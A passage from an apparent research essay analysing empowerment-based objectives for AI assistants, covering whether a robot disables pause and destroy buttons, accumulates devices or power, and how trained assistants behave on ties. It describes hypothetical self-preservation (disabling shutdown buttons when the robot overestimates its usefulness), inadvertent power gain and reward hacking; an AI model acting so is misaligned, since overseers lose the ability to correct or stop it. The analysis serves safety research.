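The qualitative conclusion still holds after recalculation, but the robot is less willing to be paused than in the published figures. The limits for the destroy button are much tighter in both versions. When the robot's help is worth 3 bits and the person pauses it in 5 percent of steps, the robot leaves the destroy button working only if the person would use it in fewer than about 1 in 400 steps by the published approximation, or 1 in 2,000 when recalculated.

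This supports Salge and Polani's conjecture for a related measure, since a robot with no self-term does protect itself. It also shows that deleting the self-term is not enough to make a robot accept shutdown. Whether it accepts depends on its estimate of how much people need it. A robot that overestimates its usefulness will disable buttons it should leave alone, and one that has made people dependent on it will have lowered x, so resisting will be correct by its own measure. The bonus for a working button also depends on which possible goals the designer includes. If the designer left out pausing and destroying the robot, the buttons would add nothing to the person's power, and the robot would disable both.

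Heitzig and Potham suggest having the robot assume that at each step it may stop working, or become corrupted and start to minimize human power. Expecting that it may break down gives the robot a reason not to let people become dependent on it. Expecting that it may be corrupted might also discourage it from gathering devices, because a corrupted robot could do more damage with twenty devices that do nothing for the person today. Their experiments don't include either assumption.

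### What deleting the self-term changes

In the building, a robot that maximizes E_H alone never takes the lift, even if the lift would give it more options, and it has no reason to go to the tools. It gives up equipment whenever doing so benefits the person. It may also restrict itself. Heitzig and Potham prove, for a simple case with one perfectly rational person, that their robot does best to make binding commitments about its future behaviour, because the person can plan better when they know what it will do. A robot with a self-term has a reason to refuse, since every commitment removes some of its own options. At λ = 0.4, it would make a promise that halved its outcomes only if the promise gave the person more than 0.4 bits.

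Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot, though indifferent to its own power, might inadvertently gain more power than the people it serves. In their example, a robot does research and reports its findings, but only the robot can understand and use some of them. Suppose one project would give the person 1 bit and the robot 10, while another would give the person 0.9 bits and the robot none. A robot that fully maximizes the human term would choose the first project, because the person gains more from it and the robot's own 10 bits don't affect the choice. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this is a problem if people's power is rising too. Those 10 bits would still add to the damage if the robot's objective or estimates went wrong.

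Deleting the self-term also leaves every tie unresolved, so the designer still has to supply a tie-break. With a poor tie-break, the person could still lose their letters, but the robot would no longer search for shelves to clear.

### Assistants that people have already trained this way

Several research groups have trained assistants by rewarding human empowerment but not the assistant's own. Their experiments could show how an assistant behaves when the human term gives no guidance.

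*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) adds human empowerment to an ordinary reward for things such as avoiding collisions. Where human empowerment is the same for every option, the ordinary reward decides, which is much safer than letting a reward for the robot's own power decide. In the paper's grid world, blocks that only the assistant could move trapped a simulated person in a corner or in the centre. With the *AvE* assistant, the person reached their goal in all 100 trials. A rival assistant that tried to infer the goal was faster if it had only two candidates to consider and one was correct. When the person was trapped in the centre and neither candidate was the true goal, the rival succeeded in only 55 percent of trials, and some of the failures happened because it had put a block on the goal.

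Du and colleagues highlighted trapped people because help matters most to them. The assistant's actions also change the human term most in these situations. But one of their illustrations contains a tie. A robot operates four doors, including one that is too small for the person and another that leads somewhere they can already go. Opening those two adds nothing to the person's empowerment, so the measure gives the robot no reason to open them or leave them shut.

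Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, trained an assistant whose only reward was an estimate of effective empowerment. In all three kitchens tested in the cooking game Overcooked, a simulated cook scored higher with this assistant than with one that acted randomly, with 91 points against 69 in the most cramped kitchen. They also prove that, under certain assumptions and with a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a lower limit on how well the person does on average across possible goals. The limit is the same for any two policies that leave the person equally empowered, so it can't be used to choose between them.

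Their main experiments measure how well the simulated person does at a task, and do not single out states where the assistant's choice makes no difference to the person. The learning method suggests that in such states, small errors in the assistant's estimates would create differences where none exist. The training algorithm, soft actor-critic, also rewards varied behaviour, which would push the assistant towards acting at random. Myers and colleagues do warn of a related danger, that an assistant able to restrict the information in its own observations may find a way to raise its reward without helping anyone.

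*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* reports that its coding assistant raised a simulated programmer's success rate on challenging problems by an average of 192 percent over a baseline trained to imitate examples. This average doesn't show how the assistant behaved when two possible contributions would have left the programmer equally empowered. In those cases, a language model is unlikely to choose each option equally often or do nothing, because its earlier training has given it strong habits. Training on human empowerment doesn't reward changing a habit that has no effect on the human term. If those habits include taking on more of a task or asking for wider access, they would act as a self-term even though the written objective doesn't include one.

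The closest thing to direct evidence is Yang and her colleagues' grid world, where an assistant trained only on the user's empowerment stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. If the user's empowerment no longer depended on where the assistant stood, then the assistant's options were tied and it happened to choose one that harmed the bystander. A proper test would put an assistant beside a person who already has everything within reach, surround the assistant with equipment the person doesn't need, and count how many pieces it picks up.
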